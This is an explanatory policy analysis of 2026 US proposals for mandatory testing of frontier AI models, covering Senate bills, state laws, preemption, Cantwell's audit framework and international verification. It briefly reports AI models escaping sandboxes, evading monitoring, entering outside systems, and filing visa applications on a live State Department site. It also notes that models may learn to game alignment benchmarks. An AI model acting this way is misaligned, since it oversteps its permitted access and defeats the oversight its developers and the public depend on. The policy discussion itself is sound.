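The Trump administration's main objection to compulsory rules is that they slow American companies down. Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in his June order, and Cruz spoke of a race with China when he announced the July hearing. On this view, every week an American model spends with government testers gives Chinese developers time to catch up or win customers.

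The harm from a delay depends on whether the wait is fixed or open-ended. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed frontier models in hacking ability. If Warner's 21-day wait delayed a release by its full length, it would use up 10 to 18 percent of that lead, and a 45-day delay would use up 21 to 38 percent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a developer can prepare its launch and run its own tests while the government has the model. It can also keep working on the next model, so a fixed wait postpones every release by the same amount without making releases less frequent.

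A delay also keeps a new model from people who would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Warner's testing facility would ease this problem for operators of critical infrastructure but not for most other defenders. His bill makes no exception for urgent corrections. If an updated model counts as a new one, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw might have to wait three weeks before releasing the corrected version.

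Lau and colleagues report that more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition in July asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers wanted governments to keep the option to "buy time to address emerging risks," but did not ask for a pause. The petition does not endorse any of the testing bills, but it weakens the claim that everyone in the industry considers speed the highest priority.

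The argument about China is stronger when a rule binds only American companies. Both Warner's bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a foreign developer that offered its model in the United States, but a company with no American staff or assets could ignore the fines. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to give the NSA its model three weeks early. The government could test the model after publication, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but then it would be too late to require a fix.

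### Smaller companies and the testing queue

A testing requirement could also strengthen the companies that already lead the industry. They have lawyers and security staff, and several have worked with CAISI for years. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment firm A16z, argued that restrictions on open-weight models would concentrate power among a few developers. Several of these companies are very large themselves, and they were writing about possible limits on access to models, not a testing bill. But their reasoning also applies to a test that only a large company can easily afford.

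The Senate bills would not necessarily exempt small companies. The usual reply, that small companies would be exempt because they can't afford to train a frontier model, is true of the spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. But Hawley and Blumenthal define a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system. A startup that adapts a large open-weight model for hospitals or law firms could fall under this definition even if it used very little computing power itself. It would then face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. Warner's definition also covers any model that someone could modify to do dangerous tasks well, whatever the size of its developer.

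Congress could fix this by exempting modifications that use only a small share of the computing power that went into the original model. The exemption would need a limit, because retraining can restore dangerous abilities at low cost.

A backlog is a separate danger. If developers submit 30 models a year and the testers can finish only 24, the backlog grows by six models each year, and a developer with six models ahead of its own waits three months for testing to begin. Large companies can survive such a wait, or lobby to shorten it, more easily than a startup with one product. Warner's bill limits the wait by letting developers release their models after a deadline, but then the models released when the testers are busiest will be the least tested.

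Warner's Board also raises a fairness concern, because its members from AI companies would help decide which capabilities make a model a frontier model, and so which competitors have to submit their models. These members would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers. Since almost any definition would affect all the major developers, the recusal rule could either exclude the industry's experts from the most important decisions or have little effect.

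### The power to block a release

Opponents also fear that a president could use a testing law against companies he dislikes. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June gave a concrete example of that danger, which worries people in both parties. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress both objected to licensing without a law. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the administration's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as haphazard. Warner's bill would still give the same administration earlier access to every frontier model, though it would not let the administration reject one.

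The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also does not expressly allow officials to reject a model for failing a test, but they could still block its release. A developer may release a model only if it is taking part in the program and has supplied whatever the department needs. The bill does not name an official to decide whether a developer has complied, set a deadline for the decision or provide an appeal. A hostile administration could keep asking for more documents and treat the developer as out of compliance.

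Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, made a similar prediction soon after the senators introduced their bill. It called the duty to supply information, backed by a heavy fine, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort." The description is fair, and the prediction has some support because the bill calls for the department to propose permanent rules. The department would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. Those options include nationalization, so the bill openly raises the possibility of government control.

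Supporters of a power to block models can answer that the government has already shown it can take a model off the market without that power. A statute could require officials to publish their standards and give reasons, and could make a blocking order expire after a fixed time. The Senate draft would let companies go to court, but that helps only if a judge can act quickly and see the evidence, some of which would be classified.

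Even a well-written procedure would protect companies only if officials had to use it. The testing provisions of Warner's bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill do not limit the Commerce Department's export powers. If Congress created a careful process for blocking models but left those powers untouched, an administration could choose whichever route gave the company fewer rights.

### Protecting what developers hand over

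Warner's bill would require every covered developer to make its frontier model's parameters available to the NSA, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department demand training data and code as well. The Congressional Research Service has raised the concern that the voluntary review could attract hackers, and this concern would apply even more to a mandatory law that required developers to provide the models themselves.

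Warner's early-warning plan also increases the number of people who might gain access to an unreleased model. Infrastructure operators, software companies, outside researchers and other agencies could use the NSA's facility. The director could limit what researchers publish to protect secrets, but that would not stop theft. King & Spalding advises developers to prepare for the secure transfer of sensitive model assets and notes that the classified part of the process remains undefined.

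The NSA has long experience of keeping secrets, which partly answers this objection. Testers could also work on an isolated machine at the developer's premises, so that there would be no second copy. Warner's bill requires "access" to a model, including its parameters, but it isn't clear whether on-site access would meet that requirement. Congress could specify whether it does, and require extra protection when a copy has to leave the company.

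Developers might also worry about the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A model good enough at hacking to need a test would be useful for breaking into those networks. The testing provisions in Warner's bill do not say whether the NSA may use a submitted model in its own operations or how long it may keep a copy. Without a rule, foreign customers could reasonably suspect that American models were being used for American espionage, and companies that had followed the law would lose business.

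### Fixes for open-weight models

Testing a model before its developer publishes the parameters is straightforward in principle. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment, so the developer would have to take part in the program first. Secrecy matters less than it does for a closed model, because the developer is about to make the parameters public.

Warner's enforcement rules would be difficult for open-weight developers to follow after publication. A developer that released a model without giving the NSA access could avoid prosecution by giving access and withdrawing the model from commerce within seven days. But taking down an open-weight model's download page would not withdraw the copies other people already have.

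The bill might also let the same developer escape the fine. The penalty applies for each day that a model "controlled by that person" remains available, and a developer could argue that it stopped controlling the model when it published the parameters. A court might therefore treat an open-weight release either as a violation that nobody can cure or as one that carries almost no fine, and neither result makes sense.

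Companies that favor open models fear that legislators will respond to such problems by banning those models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open-weight models in meetings with Warner, Cruz and Adam Schiff on July 28. Nvidia had launched an alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and others, arguing that defenders need open tools and citing the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to defend these models, since it sells the chips that many people run them on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. His company sells access to closed models and would gain if the tests slowed free competitors.

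One compromise is a staged release. The developer would first offer the model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and correct mistakes, and publish the parameters only after testers had tried to retrain the model for harmful purposes. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness but cause some delay. It would not help with a model whose dangerous abilities survived every attempt to remove them. A law has to state whether the government may forbid publication of such a model, and the published Senate bills do not.

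### What California and New York already require

While Congress debated, states passed their own laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

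New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed with a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic was the first major AI developer to support it. Anthropic has backed successively stronger bills in several states, while OpenAI has tried to get the states to agree on a common baseline.

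Neither California nor New York requires developers to submit their models to government testers or wait for approval before a release, so a strong federal testing law would add to what those states require. But the state laws already require companies to make disclosures that were once voluntary, and under SB 53 those disclosures cover some risks from models that are never released to the public.

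### The dispute over preemption

Cruz and the White House want federal rules to preempt, or override, state laws. Cruz calls the current situation a chaotic patchwork, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He has a good practical argument, since a single federal test makes more sense than 50 state ones. A developer normally releases the same model everywhere, and different deadlines and reports in each state add work without necessarily making the model safer. States also lack the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons.

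Congress could set a minimum standard and let states add to it, so it need not cancel the state laws. Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for this approach in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on September 16. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits, but they told senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

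House negotiators had already met this resistance. The first draft from Obernolte and Trahan, released in June as the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years, Roll Call (2026) reports. It would have left laws on how people use AI in place. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized." Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She thought it gave up existing and future protections for nothing in return.

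The FRONTIER Act's version of preemption was narrower. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised that change and the bill's audit requirements in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive companies' reports and help enforce the law, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the sponsors still listed the three state safety laws among those the bill would displace. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, warns that a court might strike down the federal rules after they had displaced the state laws. It also objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers across the industry.

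Senator Mark Warner has his own reason for distrust, recalling in a 2026 statement from his office that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 the year before against an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Even Amodei, whose company has to comply with the state laws, called a ten-year ban on them "too blunt." After Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal the order. Schatz's office lists Ted Lieu, who also wrote the Kill Switch Act, among the sponsors of the House version. These legislators see defending state laws and supporting federal oversight as parts of the same effort.

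If Congress trades state laws for federal testing, the state laws could end before the federal checks begin. Suppose Congress overrode state laws on the day it passed a bill, for three years as in the June draft, and the federal system took two years to produce its first independent report, as it might under the FRONTIER Act. Companies would face neither the state rules nor the independent checks meant to improve on them for two of the three years. Congress could avoid this by letting each state requirement lapse only when an equivalent federal one takes effect. Companies would have to comply with both sets of laws for a while, but that would give them a reason to help the federal system start on time.

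## Cantwell's own proposals, from voluntary standards to required audits

Cantwell's own AI legislation relied on voluntary standards until the summer of 2026. On October 7, ten weeks after the hearing, she proposed requiring developers to pass an independent audit before releasing a frontier model. Her choice of institutions changed much less, since NIST and the National Laboratories had roles in her bills well before she called for mandatory rules.

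### The law she recalled at the hearing

Cantwell opened her July 30 remarks by recalling that she and Senator Todd Young had worked on "the first federal role for our government in AI policy" about six years earlier, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript. She did not name the legislation, but her description best fits the FUTURE of AI Act, which the two senators introduced in December 2017. Congress put that bill's main provision into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill.

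That provision created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who advise the government but can't test models or require anything of developers. The 2021 law also required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023 for voluntary use. The government had already funded AI research for decades, so "first federal role" overstates what the law did. But the law did give NIST the task of writing AI safety guidance, which Cantwell now wants to turn into binding standards.

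### The Future of AI Innovation Act

In April 2024 Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with Young, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. The committee approved it that summer in a package of AI bills, but Congress did not pass it. The same four senators reintroduced it in 2026 as S. 3952, with Young as the lead sponsor. They based parts of it on the advisory committee's reports, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

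The bill would write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations with companies and other agencies. This would protect the center from being abolished by executive order. It might not have prevented the troubles of 2026, because a president can still dismiss the director of an office that Congress created or discourage the office from publishing.

NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and private companies would jointly set up testbeds with tools and environments in which companies could evaluate their own systems. The National Laboratories would supply expertise and equipment, and each company would decide whether to use them and what to do about the results. Other testbeds would use AI to discover new materials and would not involve safety.

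Much of the rest of the bill promotes AI. It would fund prize competitions on subjects such as ship propulsion and fentanyl detection, open government datasets to researchers, and form a coalition with American allies to work on common standards.

Software trade associations supported the bill, and so did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also endorsed the mandatory tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Cantwell's bill drew such broad support partly because it required nothing of developers. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* objected to this lack of requirements, warning that some companies will cut corners to get to market first if they are free to disregard best practices.

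Cantwell was more combative about state laws. In June 2025 she campaigned against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the Republican budget bill. She held a public discussion with Blackburn and the attorneys general of their two states, and she criticized a version that would have withheld broadband money from states that did not comply, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025).

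Nextgov's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Cantwell and Young both acknowledged the need for a national standard that took account of state laws. She met Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, in or shortly before March, and said that month that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works." AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) called this the first credible sign that the two parties could negotiate, but noted that she had not endorsed any provision of the White House's plan. She wanted the standard to give people "genuine assurance" that AI was safe, but had not yet said who should provide that assurance or whether developers could refuse to cooperate.

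### "Lost three years"

By September 2026, Cantwell was saying that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing for frontier models (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*). She pointed to the recent security breaches and warnings from within the industry.

The three years in the complaint began in the autumn of 2023, just before the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. Democrats controlled the Senate for more than a third of that time, and Cantwell chaired the committee responsible for NIST. She can fairly answer that she got a package of bills through the committee and that other people failed to pass it. But her main bill in that package would have kept testing voluntary. If Congress had enacted it in 2024, CAISI would probably have had a firmer legal footing by the time of the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could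 still have declined any test.

Cantwell also found a Republican partner in Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. On October 13 they wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the White House's AI task force. They said companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things.

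That number counts incidents under examination, not confirmed harm. A large count may include many trivial cases, such as a model trying a command that the sandbox blocked. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three in which its models had entered outside systems.

In their letter, the senators asked the administration to make sure CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had the budget and technical skill to keep up with new models. They also wanted the center, the Energy Department and the National Laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* adds that qualified third parties should "complement" the federal tests.

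These requests are easier for a Republican to sign than a mandate would be. An agency can have the staff and computers to test a model without having any right to receive it. In a second warning later that autumn, the two senators said AI-enabled cyber threats were outpacing the country's defenses. They asked the White House to act immediately to protect critical infrastructure, financial institutions and widely used software, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

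### What the October framework would require

Cantwell published her framework six days before the first letter with Rounds. It goes much further, and she issued it alone.

**Standards.** NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and update them as the technology changed. The standards would cover cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons, the three threats Cantwell named in July, as well as chemical and radiological weapons. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they would also cover loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from test environments. Systems with dangerous capabilities would get closer review.

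NIST cannot itself force companies to follow its standards. They become binding when another law requires their use, as with the encryption standards that federal agencies must follow. Congress would therefore have to assign enforcement to another body or make NIST a regulator, which could make companies less willing to share problems with it.

"Measurable" is a harder requirement to meet for some risks than for others. Testers can measure how far a model gets in a simulated attack on a network, and NIST could set a limit. Loss of control is much harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on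 those benchmarks.

Cotra's objection is strong against any standard that requires a model to be safe from loss of control, but weaker against a standard for the developer's conduct. An auditor could have established in June 2026, without any theory of the models' goals, that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym tests. NIST could begin with rules for developers' conduct and add limits on the models as the science improves.

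Government and independent experts would test the models continuously. Separately, no developer should release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards. A test shows what a model can do or how it behaves, while an audit checks the evidence, including test results, against a rule. The auditor need not repeat the government's tests but must be able to see the results, which will be difficult when an agency has classified them.

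The audit would also need enough auditors. If developers released about 30 models a year and each audit took six weeks, the audits would take 180 weeks of work a year, more than three teams could do working year-round. A bill would have to specify which updates need a new audit and make an exception for urgent corrections.

Developers would have to publicly disclose potential risks and their mitigations, and report safety incidents. Reportable incidents would include "unsafe recursive self-improvement," which Roll Call describes as a model developing itself or other models without human instruction.

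Incident reports can reveal dangers that an audit before release would miss. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after its practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Much of what Cantwell wants on reporting already exists in some form, but a statute would add a legal duty to report and penalties for companies that don't.

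NIST would write specialized standards for open-source models to reduce catastrophic misuse and help the United States lead in open-source AI. Ramzanali did not say in July whether a regulator could forbid the publication of a model too dangerous to fix. If the framework's general audit rule applied, the developer could not publish such a model.

The framework also covers protections for children, training for workers, human oversight of consequential decisions, and help for state and local governments in using AI to defend essential services. A committee aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill. Splitting it may be wise, since a dispute over children's chatbots could otherwise delay the testing rules.

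### What the framework leaves open

The framework contains no legislative text. The aide said details of enforcement would emerge as Cantwell's staff turned the framework into a bill and brought in partners, and might include civil or criminal penalties depending on the violation.

The penalty matters more for a required audit than for a report, because a developer earns money by skipping the audit. If Congress adopted the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day, a developer that released a model 30 days before its audit finished would owe $30 million. The largest developers under the FRONTIER Act spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The fine would be at most 0.3 percent of that, so some might choose to pay it. A court order against the release, or a fine tied to revenue, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

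Someone also has to choose the auditors. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) describes them as third parties, which suggests private firms. If developers hired and paid them, Cantwell's plan would have the same conflict of interest that researchers found among pollution auditors in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, raised an alternative in its annotated copy of OpenAI's June plan. It argued that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

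On the other side, Londono (2026) accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws. Cantwell has fought broad preemption for more than a year, so preemption is probably the hardest point to settle with Republicans. But she would have more to offer states than the sponsors of earlier proposals did. A state that refused to give up its disclosure law for a weaker federal one might reasonably give it up for a federal audit that developers have to pass.

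### How her position changed between July and October

| | S. 3952 | Press release of July 30 | Framework of October 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Voluntary | None specified | Enforceable, written by NIST |
| Who tests | Companies, with help from agencies and laboratories | Federal agencies in the lead | Government and independent experts |
| Condition for release | None | None specified | Independent audit |
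| Penalty | None | None specified | Undecided |

Cantwell retreated in one respect between July, when she wanted federal agencies to "take the lead" in testing, and October, when she proposed that they share the work with outside experts and that an independent auditor confirm that a model met the standards. The committee aide's division of the tests between national security experts and third parties fits who has the skills better than the July release did. But the aide's examples did not include hacking, where the NSA, CAISI and private firms each have a case for running the tests.

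Cantwell's letter with Rounds, less than a week later, is closer to her July position, with federal testing as the main effort and third parties as a complement. She may not have decided who should lead the testing, or she may have chosen words that a Republican colleague could accept.

The October position is much tougher in another respect, because under the framework a model that failed its audit would stay off the market. Warner's July bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act do not require a passing result before release.

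Cantwell's proposals also partly cover models that are still inside a company. Her standards would apply to development as well as deployment, and they specifically mention agents escaping from test environments. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face could have come under those standards, but it would not have been subject to the audit because OpenAI never planned to release it. Continuous testing would have had to cover it instead.

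### An international regime

At the end of the July exchange, Cantwell asked where to begin on an international regime. Ramzanali called this the hardest part, because countries' interests diverge, and offered the example of the International Telecommunication Union, which countries founded in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union to make telegraphy work across borders. He suggested starting from what each country wants, and thought they shared an interest in safety and security. Cantwell agreed but turned to how "non-proliferation regimes" had functioned.

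A country that ignores the ITU's technical standards mostly hurts itself, because its equipment won't work with everyone else's, so it has little reason to cheat. But a country may gain an advantage by secretly breaking an arms agreement that others keep, which is why the others want inspections. Some AI rules, such as a common format for reporting incidents, resemble the ITU's standards, while a limit on dangerous models is closer to arms control.

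In 2025, Cantwell called for a "technology NATO" to counter China, and S. 3952 would also bring together allies. On September 23, 2026, she joined 16 other senators in asking President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China itself. They wanted the negotiations to cover standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" that both sides were complying, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

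The senators sent the letter a day before Trump's planned summit with Xi Jinping, too late to shape much of the preparation. They address a weakness of American testing bills, which do little about Chinese developers, but they do not explain how verification would work. The nuclear precedent also helps less than Cantwell's remark suggests.

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that material can't be in two places at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, does something close to bookkeeping:

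missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should hold 90. If inspectors measure 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the agency treats as potentially enough for one bomb. Measurement errors complicate this, but the inspectors know what they are looking for. They can also seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that reveal traces of enrichment.

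Such a sum doesn't work for a model, because copying its parameters leaves the original in place, and an inspector who finds the declared copy learns nothing about others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Retraining it for a forbidden purpose also leaves no physical residue.

Recognizing a dangerous model is also difficult. No instrument can measure a model's abilities as a single number, the way one can measure uranium enrichment, so inspectors would face all the usual difficulties of testing. The other country might also refuse them the access they needed, because they could copy the model or learn how its developer built it.

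Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to confirm that the model in service is the one they tested. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string. It would not rule out the existence of other models. Data centers are easier to monitor than software. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips and enormous amounts of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and check power use. These checks would work best for detecting large training runs. They would miss a stolen copy running on a few machines, and they would become less useful as developers learned to train capable models with less computing power.

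The nuclear non-proliferation model also does not fit the two leading AI countries, the United States and China. The 1968 treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive inspections but exempts five recognized nuclear powers, including both of these countries. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, since each rival let the other's inspectors onto its bases. However, those inspectors were verifying the destruction of missiles, which are large physical objects, unlike AI models.

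### Cantwell's prospects after the elections

Democrats won both houses in November and take control on January 3, 2027. In October, Roll Call said Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, depending on the election. By custom, the senior member of the new majority gets the post. Cantwell was still the likely chair in early December because the Senate formally fills these positions after a new Congress convenes.

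The chair decides which bills the committee considers and what its hearings examine. Roll Call reported that Cantwell was not part of the talks on the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, but she would be much harder to leave out as chair. She could also take up Ramzanali's call for an investigation of the OpenAI incident and seek the records from May and June that the company's outside reviewers did not examine.

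Passing a law would be harder. Senator Hickenlooper wrote in a letter published by his office (2026) that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united party would need at least four Republicans. Rounds is an obvious person to ask, but he has signed letters about capacity, not a bill with mandatory audits. President Trump could also veto the bill.

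Cantwell's committee also does not oversee all the institutions she wants to use. It has authority over NIST, but the Energy Committee oversees most of the National Laboratories, and the Armed Services Committee oversees the nuclear weapons program. A bill that assigned work to all these institutions would have to satisfy several committee chairs.

Some Democrats want a new body for this reason, among others. In his November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper proposed considering a Select Committee on AI to help the Senate keep pace, which he said could complement the existing committees. He also wanted the next leader to have a plan ready on the first day, including support for third-party evaluation, and to consider banning AI that improves itself. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) placed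 the proposal within a wider debate among Senate Democrats over how to set rules quickly.

*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied with a different plan. He proposed a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate and stronger oversight by the existing committees. He also promised to advance legislation that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. He and Cantwell want much the same thing on evaluation.

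The effect on Cantwell depends on the new committee's powers. Most joint committees study a subject and hold hearings but can't send a bill to the floor. Such a committee would leave her to write a testing law, and might help by gathering evidence from agencies outside her jurisdiction. A select committee with power over legislation, like the one on intelligence, could take the subject away from her or add another round of negotiation. Any new committee would also take time to set up, because it needs members, staff and, for this subject, security clearances.

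Democrats also plan to use their new powers for investigations, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) track those that members have announced in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats have chosen as the next speaker, promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. NIST and CAISI are part of that department. Cantwell may therefore have to ask Congress to give more money and authority over AI to a department that her own party is investigating, unless she moves the standards work elsewhere or writes stronger protections for NIST into her bill.
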